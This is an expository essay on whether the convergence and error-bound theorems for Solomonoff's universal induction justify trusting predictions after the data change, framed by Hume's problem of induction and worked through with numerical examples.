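# Do convergence theorems for universal induction justify trusting predictions after the data change?

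## Hume's argument, sequence prediction and distribution shift

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It averages the predictions of every sequence-generating rule that a computer program could calculate, giving more weight to rules with shorter programs. As symbols arrive, weight moves towards the rules that gave those symbols high probability. Solomonoff later proved that the method's total expected error stays finite whenever one of the rules it averages generates the data.

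People who rely on a forecaster, though, mostly worry that the world will stop behaving as it did. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this worry its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and then more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

### Hume's two-part argument

Bread of a certain look and texture has always nourished the people who ate it, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume points out that "such bread has nourished" and "such bread will nourish" are different propositions, and asks what reasoning leads from the first to the second. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, he writes that if reason made this step, it would rely on the principle that cases we have not experienced must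 resemble those we have, and that the course of nature stays the same. He then asks what argument could support that principle. Philosophers now call it the uniformity principle.

He allows two kinds. A demonstrative argument works from the relations between ideas alone, as geometry does, and nobody can deny its conclusion without contradiction. A probable argument concerns matters of fact and draws on experience. ("Probable" here covers everyday factual reasoning and has little to do with calculating odds.)

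Demonstration cannot establish the principle, because people can conceive of its being false. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Nobody expects these things, but they involve no contradiction, so no proof can rule them out. The same is true of a morning on which the sun does not rise.

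Probable argument also fails, but because it is circular. Experience informs people only about particular objects at particular times. To infer anything unobserved, they need the relation of cause and effect, and they know about causes only because they have found one sort of thing constantly joined to another. Applying that knowledge to a new case assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. So anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform until now is assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is what they set out to prove.

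Hume considers the reply that past loaves show bread has a hidden power to nourish, which will work again. He grants the power for the sake of argument, but experience shows only that those loaves had it at that time. To infer from the next loaf's appearance that it has the power too, a person must again assume that new cases resemble old ones. If the person answers that the appearance and the power have gone together so far, applying that pattern to the next loaf requires the same assumption.

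Hume accepted induction in practice. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", he wrote, but he wanted to know the foundation of the inference, and thought it was habit. Commentators still disagree about how much he meant to conclude. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reports that some scholars read him as describing how the mind works, without judging whether its inferences are justified.

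In the 2018 edition of the entry *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson takes "demonstrative" to cover all reasoning that makes no appeal to observation. On this reading, the demonstrative half of Hume's argument covers convergence theorems, because their proofs make no such appeal. Henderson also notes a possible gap in that half: even if nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish, somebody might still prove that it very probably will. It is disputed whether Solomonoff's theorem provides such a proof.

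The worry also has a modern form that needs only counting. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0, but the data give no reason to prefer that answer. The preference is an inductive assumption, which is whatever a method takes for granted about how unseen data relate to seen data.

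### Predicting one symbol at a time

In Solomonoff's setting, a string of 0s and 1s arrives one symbol at a time, and before each symbol the predictor states a probability that it will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that many other inference problems, including classification, can take this form. If 1 stands for a loaf that nourished and 0 for one that did not, Hume's eater has seen a long string of 1s and wants to predict the next symbol.

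A source is a rule that gives the probability of each next symbol given the symbols so far. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a source μ by the probability μ(x) it assigns to every finite string x of 0s and 1s. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-symbol extensions must add up to the probability of the string itself, so that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The probability that a 1 follows x is then μ(x1) divided by μ(x). A fair coin is a source that gives every string of length t the probability 2⁻ᵗ. A source can also be deterministic. For example, the source that always produces 010101… gives probability 1 to each beginning of that sequence and 0 to every other string. A source is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. The letter μ usually stands for the true source, the one that generates the data.

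The usual measure of how bad a forecast was here is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, and it rains for ten days and stays dry on the eleventh. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, on each rainy day. On the dry day it is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, as much as about 22 rainy days. The total is about 4.84 bits. A rival who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day loses exactly one bit a day, or 11 bits in total. The forecaster's regret, meaning its own total minus the rival's on the same sequence, is therefore about −6.16 bits, so its confidence helped overall despite the large loss on the last day. If it had given rain a probability of 1, its loss on the dry day would have been infinite.

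Under log loss, a forecaster's daily losses sum to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string (here 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1). Comparing two predictors' total losses on a sequence therefore means comparing the probabilities they gave to that sequence.

### Complexity

Solomonoff's average favours rules with short programs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer (a machine that can run any program). For example, if a string of a million digits repeats 01 throughout, a program of a few hundred bits can print it by writing "01" half a million times. But if the string records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will print it, because the digits have no pattern and the program has to contain them.

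The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, so fewer than one in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Sources have complexity as well, and a source can be far simpler than its output. A tiny program can specify a fair coin, although nearly every long string the coin produces is patternless. Solomonoff's theorem, as Li and Teng (2026) state it in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, limits the total expected squared error to the order of K(μ), the complexity of the source, however long the sequence runs.

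What counts as a short description also depends on the choice of computer, because computers differ in what they already have built in. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, which can be specified by its full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or, for a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet". Moving from one universal computer to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every object, but that number may be large.

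### Two ways for the data to change

Distribution shift means that the data a predictor faces come from a different rule than the data it learned from. The term covers two situations, which affect the predictor very differently.

Suppose a commuter's bus has come at about 8:10 on 300 mornings. On the 301st, a new timetable takes effect and the bus comes at 8:25. The commuter waits an extra 15 minutes that day, and perhaps the next, then starts leaving home later. This is a shift within a sequence, in which the pattern changes while the predictor continues to see outcomes and update.

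Data can shift between training and use. Suppose a phone app has learned to name mushrooms from labelled photographs taken in Scottish woods, and a walker uses it in Japan, where some edible-looking species are poisonous. The app receives no feedback on whether its names are right.

The bus example fits Solomonoff's setting without special treatment. Each morning is recorded as 1 if the bus comes before 8:15 and 0 if it comes later. Let α be the source that describes the old timetable and β the source that describes the new one. A third source, γ, uses α's probabilities for the first 300 symbols and β's after that. It meets both of Sterkenburg's conditions, since neither requires a source to treat every day alike. If α and β are computable, so is γ, and its program need only contain theirs, the number 300 (nine bits, and a few more to mark where the number ends) and some instructions for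 joining them. Under γ, the change on morning 301 is part of the rule. The date need not be fixed in advance, because a source can instead give each morning a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing a new timetable. This approach covers every change except those that no computable source describes, even probabilistically.

The existence of γ does not mean that anyone foresees the change. For 300 mornings α and γ give identical probabilities, so their relative weight stays the same as it was before the first bus. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented colour word "grue", which *The Problem of Induction* explains. A thing is grue if it is green when observed before some time t, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald observed before t fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

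Data from after the change do distinguish γ from α. Suppose α gives an early bus a probability of 0.99 and β gives it 0.01. Each late bus then multiplies the weight of γ relative to α by 99. If γ takes 20 more bits to write down than α, its initial weight is about a millionth of α's, because the weight of a source before any data is roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity. After three late buses the two weights are almost equal, and after a fourth the weight of γ is about ninety times that of α.

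The app has no equivalent of those four mornings. Suppose two rules for naming mushrooms agree on every Scottish photograph but disagree about a Japanese species. Training doesn't change their relative weight, and neither does answering ten thousand questions in use, because the app never receives a correct answer. If the app favours the wrong rule, it can repeat the same mistake for as long as people use it, and its total error grows with the number of photographs. The new photographs may show that the mushrooms look unfamiliar, but they don't show what the mushrooms are called. One could still write training and use as a single sequence, but the predictor wouldn't see the symbols that would correct it, and Solomonoff's theorem concerns a predictor that sees every symbol.

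In some intermediate cases, a predictor stops training but still gets feedback. Li and Teng analyse a predictor trained on one mix of sources and then used on the same sources in different proportions. Its internal settings stay fixed after training, but it receives each outcome of the current sequence and can adapt to it, much as a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of text) adapts to the earlier text in a document.

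### What trusting a predictor could mean

Suppose someone assures the commuter, on the evening before morning 301, that she can trust her way of guessing bus times. She might take this to mean that the bus will probably come at 8:10 tomorrow. That is a claim about a single prediction, the kind of claim Hume wanted a foundation for. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, whom *The Problem of Induction* quotes, likewise demanded that any defence of induction give a reason to think that an inductive conclusion is likely to be true.

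She might also take it as a claim about the long run, that after enough mornings her probabilities will settle close to the right ones. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for a source μ if, with probability 1 according to μ, its predictions converge to those of μ. More generally, a predictor is reliable if it succeeds in every circumstance of a stated kind, such as for every computable source. A reliable predictor can still be badly wrong tomorrow, because convergence in this sense doesn't specify when its predictions will become accurate.

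Or the assurance might be only that no other method available to her would do better. Hans Reichenbach, who thought Hume's argument unassailable, defended induction this way. According to *The Problem of Induction*, he compared it to an operation on a sick man. The physician does not know whether the operation will save him, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. The corresponding property of a predictor is optimality, which means doing nearly as well as any rival of a stated kind, whether or not any of them succeeds. Low regret is evidence only of optimality. For example, no method can be expected to beat a constant forecast of one half on tosses of a fair coin, yet that forecast still incurs a loss of one bit per toss.

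## What the convergence theorems prove

The Solomonoff predictor is optimal relative to computable predictors and reliable for computable sources. The proofs of both properties start from the same inequality about weighted averages, which can be derived in one line.

### The universal mixture

Take a list of sources μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight w₁, w₂, w₃, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of these sources, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), gives each string x the weighted average of the probabilities that the sources give it:

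ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture is universal if the list contains every computable source. Such a list exists because every computable source has a program, and programs are finite strings, which can be listed in order of length. As with any source, the mixture's probability that a 1 follows x is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x).

Suppose, for example, that the mixture ξ contains two sources, "always 1" and a fair coin, each with weight ½. In terms of Hume's bread, the first source is a law that every loaf nourishes, and the second makes each loaf nourish with probability ½. Before anyone eats, the mixture gives the first loaf a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of nourishing. After three nourishing loaves, ξ(111) is ½ + 1/16 = 9/16 and ξ(1111) is ½ + 1/32 = 17/32, so the fourth loaf gets 17/18, or about 0.94. Updating the weights gives the same result. The law gave 111 eight times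 the probability that the coin did, so its weight rises from ½ to 8/9, and 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½ = 17/18.

With infinitely many sources, the weights have to shrink fast enough to keep their sum at or below 1. Weights of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the source, do this as long as no program is the beginning of another program. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves it with intervals. The program 011 takes up the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin 0.011, a stretch of length 2⁻³. If no program begins another, these stretches never overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1. (If they add up to less, dividing every weight by the total makes the mixture a proper source and only raises the weights.)

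### Regret on every sequence

Nothing in the sum that defines ξ(x) is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term. For every source μ on the list, with weight w, and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

This is domination: the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, and the fraction does not shrink as the string grows. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

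−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ μ(x) is the total loss of a rival who predicts with μ. So the mixture's regret against that rival is at most log₂(1/w) bits, or K bits when the weights are 2⁻ᴷ. Sterkenburg presents this as the optimality theorem for mixtures. It holds on every finite sequence, whatever produced it, because the proof doesn't assume a true source.

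In the two-source example each weight is ½, so the limit on regret is one bit. If two loaves nourish and the third does not, the law assigns the string 110 probability 0, so ξ(110) is ½ × ⅛ = 1/16 and the mixture's total loss is 4 bits. The coin's loss is 3 bits, so the mixture's regret relative to the coin is one bit, exactly the limit. The law's loss is infinite. If a rival has a complexity of 100 bits and the sequence runs for a million symbols, the mixture's average regret is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

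Log loss is also a code length, which helps explain the K bits. Bédard gives the example of eight horses, of which the favourite wins half the time and each of the four weakest wins one race in 64. The shortest code for reporting winners uses one bit for the favourite and six for each of those four, which in each case is minus the logarithm of the probability. A sender could therefore transmit a string x by first naming a source, using K bits, and then encoding x with that source's probabilities. The regret bound means that a code built on the mixture is never longer than this two-part code, whichever source the sender picks with hindsight.

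But the rival may also do badly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes how to build a sequence against any given predictor by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. The predictor then loses at least one bit per step. The regret bound still holds when the sequence is built against the universal mixture. Since the mixture has lost at least t bits after t steps, every computable rival of complexity K must have lost at least t − K. The mixture is optimal on this sequence, but a predictor that gave every symbol a probability of ½ would do about as well.

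The argument requires positive weights, but it doesn't require simpler sources to have more weight. Any other positive weights would give the same kind of bound with different constants. Sterkenburg doubts that the theorem supports Occam's razor (the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations) because the bound follows from domination, and the preference for short programs affects only how large the bound is.

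### Solomonoff's error bound

A regret bound supports conclusions about the true probabilities only if we assume that a source on the list, μ, generates the data. Solomonoff's 1978 error bound requires this assumption. A later paper, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the bound the key result that justifies using the predictor on long sequences of low complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives a current derivation that starts from domination.

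Domination implies that log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) for every string x. Its average over all strings of length n, weighted by their probability under μ, is therefore also at most K(μ) bits. This average is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between μ and ξ. It equals the expected extra log loss from predicting with ξ when μ is true.

The proof then divides this total among the individual predictions. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the relative entropy for the whole string is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step. None of these is negative, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. The sum over all steps is therefore at most K(μ) bits, and good predictions later can't reduce what earlier bad ones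 have added to it.

Last, an inequality named after Mark Pinsker turns relative entropy into distance between probabilities. Let p be the true probability that the next symbol is a 1, and q the predicted one. The relative entropy at that step, measured with natural logarithms, is at least 2(p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, for example, the relative entropy is about 0.37 and 2(p − q)² is 0.32. The prediction is off by the same amount for a 0 as for a 1, so 2(p − q)² is the squared error added up over both symbols. Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms multiplies the allowance by ln 2, or about 0.693. The result is that

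the expected squared error, summed over all steps and both symbols, is at most K(μ) × ln 2.

The limit does not depend on the length n. Rathmanner and Hutter add a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff counts only the error in the probability of a 1, so his limit is half as large. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the result from two symbols to any finite alphabet, and to other classes of sources and other weights.

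In the two-source mixture, each source has a weight of ½, or one bit, so the limit is 0.69. If every loaf nourishes, the squared errors over all time add up to about 0.21. If the coin is the true source, their expected total is about 0.42. The total is higher for the coin because its first few tosses may all come up 1, which moves the mixture towards the law before it moves back.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that a finite expected total implies that the errors on a single sequence go to zero with probability 1. This is reliability in Sterkenburg's sense. The theorem still allows exceptions on sequences that have probability zero, such as a fair coin landing on 1 forever. The two-source mixture would then become more and more certain that the next result is 1, while the coin's own probability stayed at ½.

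The theorem implies that the average squared error over the first n symbols is at most a constant divided by n. Solomonoff writes that the errors must fall more rapidly than 1/n, which is too strong if it refers to each step. Suppose the squared error is 1/k² at step 2ᵏ, for steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and zero at all other steps. These errors add up to less than 1.65, yet at step 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, the squared error is 1/400, thousands of times larger than 1/n. The result from Goldberg and colleagues also allows exceptions. For a source whose program has s bits, once the number of observations is large enough compared with s/(ε²δ), the predictions are within ε of the truth on all but a fraction δ of the steps, but the proof doesn't identify which steps are the exceptions.

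The limit is also hard to apply in advance because, as Solomonoff points out, nobody normally knows K(μ). K(μ) depends on the whole rule, including what the rule will do later. In Solomonoff's example, a source that can answer questions about linguistics as well as algebra has a much longer description than one that handles only algebra. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693. Each error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 counts for 0.02 toward that limit, so a forecaster should expect at most about 35,000 steps with errors that large. That is a tiny fraction of a billion steps, but in a sequence of 30,000 steps, the limit would allow an error that large at every step.

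People often need a guess rather than a probability. Leike collects results comparing the mistakes of a predictor that always guesses its most probable symbol with those of someone who knows μ. Even that person makes infinitely many mistakes if the source is random enough, so the results concern the predictor's extra mistakes. In general, the expected number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the square root of the number the informed person makes. It stays finite if the true probabilities keep a minimum distance from ½, because it is then at most the relative entropy divided by that distance. For a source of 1,000 bits whose probabilities are always 0.9 or 0.1, this bound is 693/0.4, or about 1,730 extra mistakes over all time.

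### A source of 1,000 bits

For deterministic sources, a more direct argument bounds the number of bad steps without averaging. Suppose the true source is deterministic and has a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters. The source gives probability 1 to every beginning of its own sequence, so by domination the mixture gives each beginning a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave each symbol as it came. Whenever the predictor gives the true symbol a probability below ½, the product falls by more than half. Since the product starts no higher than 1 and never drops below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs. Leike derives the same limit for the number of wrong guesses.

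Confident mistakes add more to the total loss, which can't exceed 1,000 bits, so the predictor can make fewer of them. If it gives the true symbol a probability of only 0.01, it loses about 6.6 bits at that step, so this can happen at most 150 times. Giving the true symbol 0.99 loses about 0.0145 bits, so there can be up to about 69,000 steps at which the predictor gives it 0.99 or less. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* has a related limit on how far the probability of the true symbol falls short of 1. Added up over all steps, this shortfall is at most K(μ) × ln 2, which here is 693.

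The theorems don't determine when the bad predictions occur. Suppose a 1,000-bit program stores the results of 950 coin tosses and uses the other 50 bits for instructions (on a computer with a suitably terse language). One version prints the 950 stored digits first and then prints 1s forever. Another prints them at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and prints 1s everywhere else. The two programs are about equally long, so the same limit of roughly 1,000 applies to both sequences. Because the stored digits came from coin tosses, any predictor will get about half of them wrong on average. The last of these digits appears at step 950 in the first sequence and at step 2⁹⁴⁹, a number with 286 digits, in the second.

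Someone watching the second sequence will see ever longer runs of correct, confident predictions, with an occasional surprise. She can never tell from the theorem whether the surprises have ended. To calculate how many bits of the allowance were left, she would need to know the length of the source's program and how much of the allowance the predictor had used. Even then, she would not know when the predictor would lose the remaining bits.

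### Probabilities for the whole future

Solomonoff's bound applies to predictions of the next symbol. The eater in Hume's bread example might also want to know how probable it is that bread will nourish her for the rest of her life, or forever. Small errors in single predictions can add up to a large error in a prediction about a long period.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor that shows the difference. After n symbols that were all 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 nourishing loaves, that is 301/302, or about 0.997. But the probability that the next 300 loaves all nourish is the product of 300 such probabilities, which is 301/601, barely more than one half. For the next 3,000 loaves it is about 9%. If bread always nourishes, the rule's probability that the next loaf will nourish converges to 1, but its probability that all future loaves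 will nourish stays at zero, no matter how many have nourished so far.

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a dominating mixture does not have this defect. Their theorem covers every event that concerns the infinite sequence, such as "all later symbols are 1" or "the long-run share of 1s is below one half". With probability 1 under μ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the predictor and the true source give to any such event, given the symbols so far, goes to zero. In the two-source example, after ten nourishing loaves, the mixture gives the law that all future loaves will nourish a probability of 1,024/1,025, which is possible because it gave the law half of its weight before the first loaf.

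QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes the theorem in terms of two people who start with different probabilities and watch the same data. If the second person gives zero probability only to events that the first also gives zero, a condition called absolute continuity, then the first person's probability that they will come to agree about the entire future is 1. Absolute continuity is weaker than domination, so a universal mixture meets it for every computable source. Leike applies the theorem to a well-known puzzle about ravens. If the true source never produces a non-black raven, the mixture's probability for "all ravens are black" goes to 1, although nobody ever sees more than finitely many ravens.

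The argument for convergence uses the ratio of the probability that ξ gave to the symbols so far to the probability that μ gave them. If μ is true, the expected value of this ratio after the next symbol is never higher than its present value. A theorem about such quantities (martingales, in the simplest case) guarantees that the ratio converges to a finite number with probability 1. That number can't be zero, because domination keeps the ratio from falling below w. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, no continuation that μ makes likely can change it much, so ξ and μ give nearly the same probabilities to those continuations.

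This proof doesn't limit how long the ratio takes to settle. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error, though not when the errors occur, while the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no numerical bound. In the sequence that spreads 950 stored digits over the powers of two, the last two of those digits are 2⁹⁴⁸ steps apart. The predictor is almost certainly right about the next symbol at nearly every step in between. Yet throughout that time it has no basis for predicting the final stored digit, so it gives the future that will actually happen a probability of only about one half, while the true source gives it 1.

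The condition on the predictor can't be relaxed much either. Leike reports a converse by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Apart from a technical condition about finite strings, if a predictor's probabilities for the whole future converge to those of the true source, the predictor must satisfy absolute continuity with respect to that source. So it can't start by ruling out anything the true source makes possible. Laplace's rule fails this test when bread always nourishes, because it gives zero probability to the only sequence that can occur.

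### The Solomonoff–Levin version

The mixture described so far contains exactly the computable sources. A list of them exists, but no program can print it, because no general method can tell programs that calculate a probability for every string from those that run forever on some strings. As a result, no program can calculate the mixture.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained another construction, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. It does not require every program on the list to work. A universal computer reads random bits, as if from coin tosses, and prints symbols that it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A 20-bit program that prints x adds 2⁻²⁰ to this probability, so short programs count for more without anyone assigning weights.

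Unlike an ordinary source, the computer can print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. For example, suppose a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints 010101… without end, and if it is 1, the machine prints a single 0 and then nothing more. The output begins with 0 with probability 1, with 01 with probability ½, and with 00 with probability 0. The probabilities of 01 and 00 add up to only ½ because half the time no symbol follows the first 0. A function whose values for x0 and x1 may add up to less than its value for x is called a semimeasure.

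Semimeasures that come from such machines are semi-computable. A program can approximate their values from below, with estimates that only rise, but it may never be able to tell how close an estimate is. The advantage is that a program can list all of these machines, including the faulty ones. M is itself a semi-computable semimeasure, and it dominates every other one, and therefore every computable source. Sterkenburg explains that semimeasures were introduced because no computable source dominates all the others.

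Solomonoff preferred to normalise M, which means rescaling its predictions at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. In the example above, normalised M predicts a 1 after 0 with certainty. Leike shows that rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so domination still holds, and so does the error bound. The mathematician Péter Gács proved that the bound also holds without normalising, though Solomonoff notes that the constant is then larger.

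The change does not produce a predictor that anyone can run. A prediction is the ratio of two values, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of each value only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. That ratio eventually settles on the right prediction, but no program can tell when it has. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can be reliable for every computable source. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that much has been gained. If we accept an uncomputable predictor, the plain mixture of computable sources is just as reliable and rests on a more natural assumption, that some computable source generates the data.

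### Conditions that the theorems share

All of these results concern predictions along the sequence that actually occurs. If the true source prints only 1s, the error bound limits the predictor's errors after 1, 11, 111 and so on. It does not limit the predictor's errors after 1110, because the true source gives that string a probability of zero. At any stage, the predictor can be badly wrong about what would have come next if the last symbol had been different.

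The predictor sees every outcome, as the commuter does and the mushroom app does not. It also has unlimited time to calculate. Goldberg and colleagues describe a version with limited running time, but it depends on the unproved assumption that a fast algorithm can estimate a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity. They add that very general learning problems are intractable if certain cryptographic conjectures are true.

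| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | The rival has weight w in the mixture. No assumption about what generates the data. | Regret of at most log₂(1/w) bits on every finite sequence | Whether the rival, or anyone else, predicts well |
| Solomonoff's error bound | A computable source μ generates the data. | Expected squared error of at most K(μ) × ln 2 in total, plus a constant; predictions of the next symbol converge with probability 1 under μ | The value of K(μ), which steps have the errors, and sequences outside the set that has probability 1 |
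| Deterministic case | A deterministic computable source generates the data. | At most about K(μ) steps at which the true symbol gets less than ½ | Which steps these are |
| Blackwell–Dubins theorem | The predictor gives zero probability only to events that also have zero probability under μ. | Probabilities for the whole future converge with probability 1 under μ | How long this takes, and sequences outside the set that has probability 1 |
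| Error bound for the Solomonoff–Levin version | A computable source μ generates the data. | The same kind of limit on total error, from a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below | When an approximate prediction is close enough to use, and which steps have the errors |

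## The view that universal induction is reliable enough to trust

Solomonoff's error bound applies whenever the data come from a computable source, and the method's defenders think this is nearly always the case. According to the tribute *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a fully general theory of induction, without the shortcomings he saw in an earlier attempt by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that he found one, and that it solves the problem of inductive inference in much the sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, are more cautious. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, they write that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution".

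### How little the bound assumes

Every predictor has to assume something. If all strings of the same length were equally probable, as they are for a fair coin, no amount of data would help predict the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter think it absurd to treat the real world this way. They argue that Solomonoff's method needs the data to have some structure, but that nobody has to say in advance what kind.

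Solomonoff's bound requires only that the source of the data be computable, which Rathmanner and Hutter call "a very weak assumption". Statisticians often assume more, for example that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A commuter's data don't meet that stronger assumption if the bus company changes the timetable.

Assuming that the source is computable is slightly stronger than learning requires. The domination argument works for any list of sources, so one could add incomputable ones, such as every source that a program could calculate if it could also look up which programs eventually stop. Each of these sources has a program, so they can all be listed and given positive weights, and the larger mixture is reliable for all of them. But no list contains every possible source, because there are too many. The better argument for stopping at computable sources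 is that they already include every rule a scientist could write down and use to calculate a forecast.

Computable sources also include any finite past followed by any computable future. The assumption therefore doesn't require the future to resemble the past in any obvious way, and this is the core of the case for reliability. A source whose pattern changes by a computable rule, as with the new bus timetable, is still computable, so the limit on total error includes any errors the change causes, however long the sequence runs.

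Solomonoff himself raises the natural objection that nobody would expect the errors to stay small if the questions suddenly switched from algebra to linguistics. He answers that the complexity of the source "suddenly increases" at the switch, which allows new errors. Strictly speaking, the complexity doesn't increase, because the source that generates the whole series of answers covered both subjects from the start. The larger limit on errors therefore applied all along, but the questioner had no way of knowing that while every question was about algebra.

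If the company changes its timetable at random, with a fixed small chance each morning, the predictor can still learn the true probabilities. It will be wrong on the morning of a change, but so will someone who knows exactly how the company behaves. Defenders can fairly say that this error is not a flaw in the predictor.

Rathmanner and Hutter go further and claim to have quantified Hume's uniformity principle. After the predictor has seen a string x of n symbols, its expected future error is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant. Here K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the source μ when x is available as input. This bound uses a slightly different distance between probabilities to measure error. In their example, a source repeats one complicated image of about a million bits forever. The original limit is about 693,000. Once the predictor has seen the image,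 a short program can describe the source by copying the image from x, so the limit on future error becomes very small. If the future is nothing like the past, x doesn't help describe μ, and the limit stays close to its original value.

The bound holds whether or not nature is uniform, and it is tighter when nature is uniform. But K(μ|x) depends on what the source will do next, which the commuter can't determine from the records available on morning 300.

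### Confirming a law

The defenders have a second argument, which is that universal induction can come to believe a general law and some older methods can't. Laplace's rule of succession is their standard comparison. The rule treats the data as tosses of a coin whose bias might be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely beforehand. Averaged over those biases, the probability of n 1s in a row is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the value for n + N symbols by the value for n gives the probability that the next N symbols are all 1s:

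(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

However large n is, this falls to zero as N grows. (One formula in Rathmanner and Hutter has n/(n + N), which is a slip.)

Laplace applied the rule to sunrises. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, which gives odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the same formula gives a probability of about half a percent that it will rise every day for the next million years. Laplace added that the odds he gave for tomorrow were only for someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises.

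The philosopher Patrick Maher argued that nobody needs laws about infinitely many cases. Rathmanner and Hutter reply with an example. Suppose there are a million ravens in the world and the first thousand observed are all black. A model of the kind Maher used gives a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, that all million are black. Someone who trusted this model would be almost sure that a non-black raven exists, despite never having seen one.

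The starting weights cause this. "All ravens are black" corresponds to a bias of exactly 1, and a single point on a continuous line has zero weight, which no data can raise. The obvious fix is to give half the weight to that point and spread the other half over the line as before. After n ravens, all black, the probability that all ravens are black is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.9% after the same thousand ravens.

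Singling out a bias of 1 seems arbitrary, because a bias of 0 or ½ also looks like a reasonable law, and perhaps 1/π does too. No prior can give every possible bias a positive weight, because there are uncountably many. But the computable ones can be listed, and a universal mixture gives each of them a positive weight. It does the same for computable sources whose draws aren't independent, so it can confirm laws without assuming independence.

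Before any data, the mixture gives the endless sequence of 1s a probability L, which is at least the weight of the source "always 1" and therefore above zero. The probability of n 1s in a row, ξ(1ⁿ), falls towards L as n grows. After n 1s, the probability that all later symbols are 1s is L/ξ(1ⁿ), which therefore rises towards 1. Under Laplace's rule L is zero, so this probability is zero for every n.

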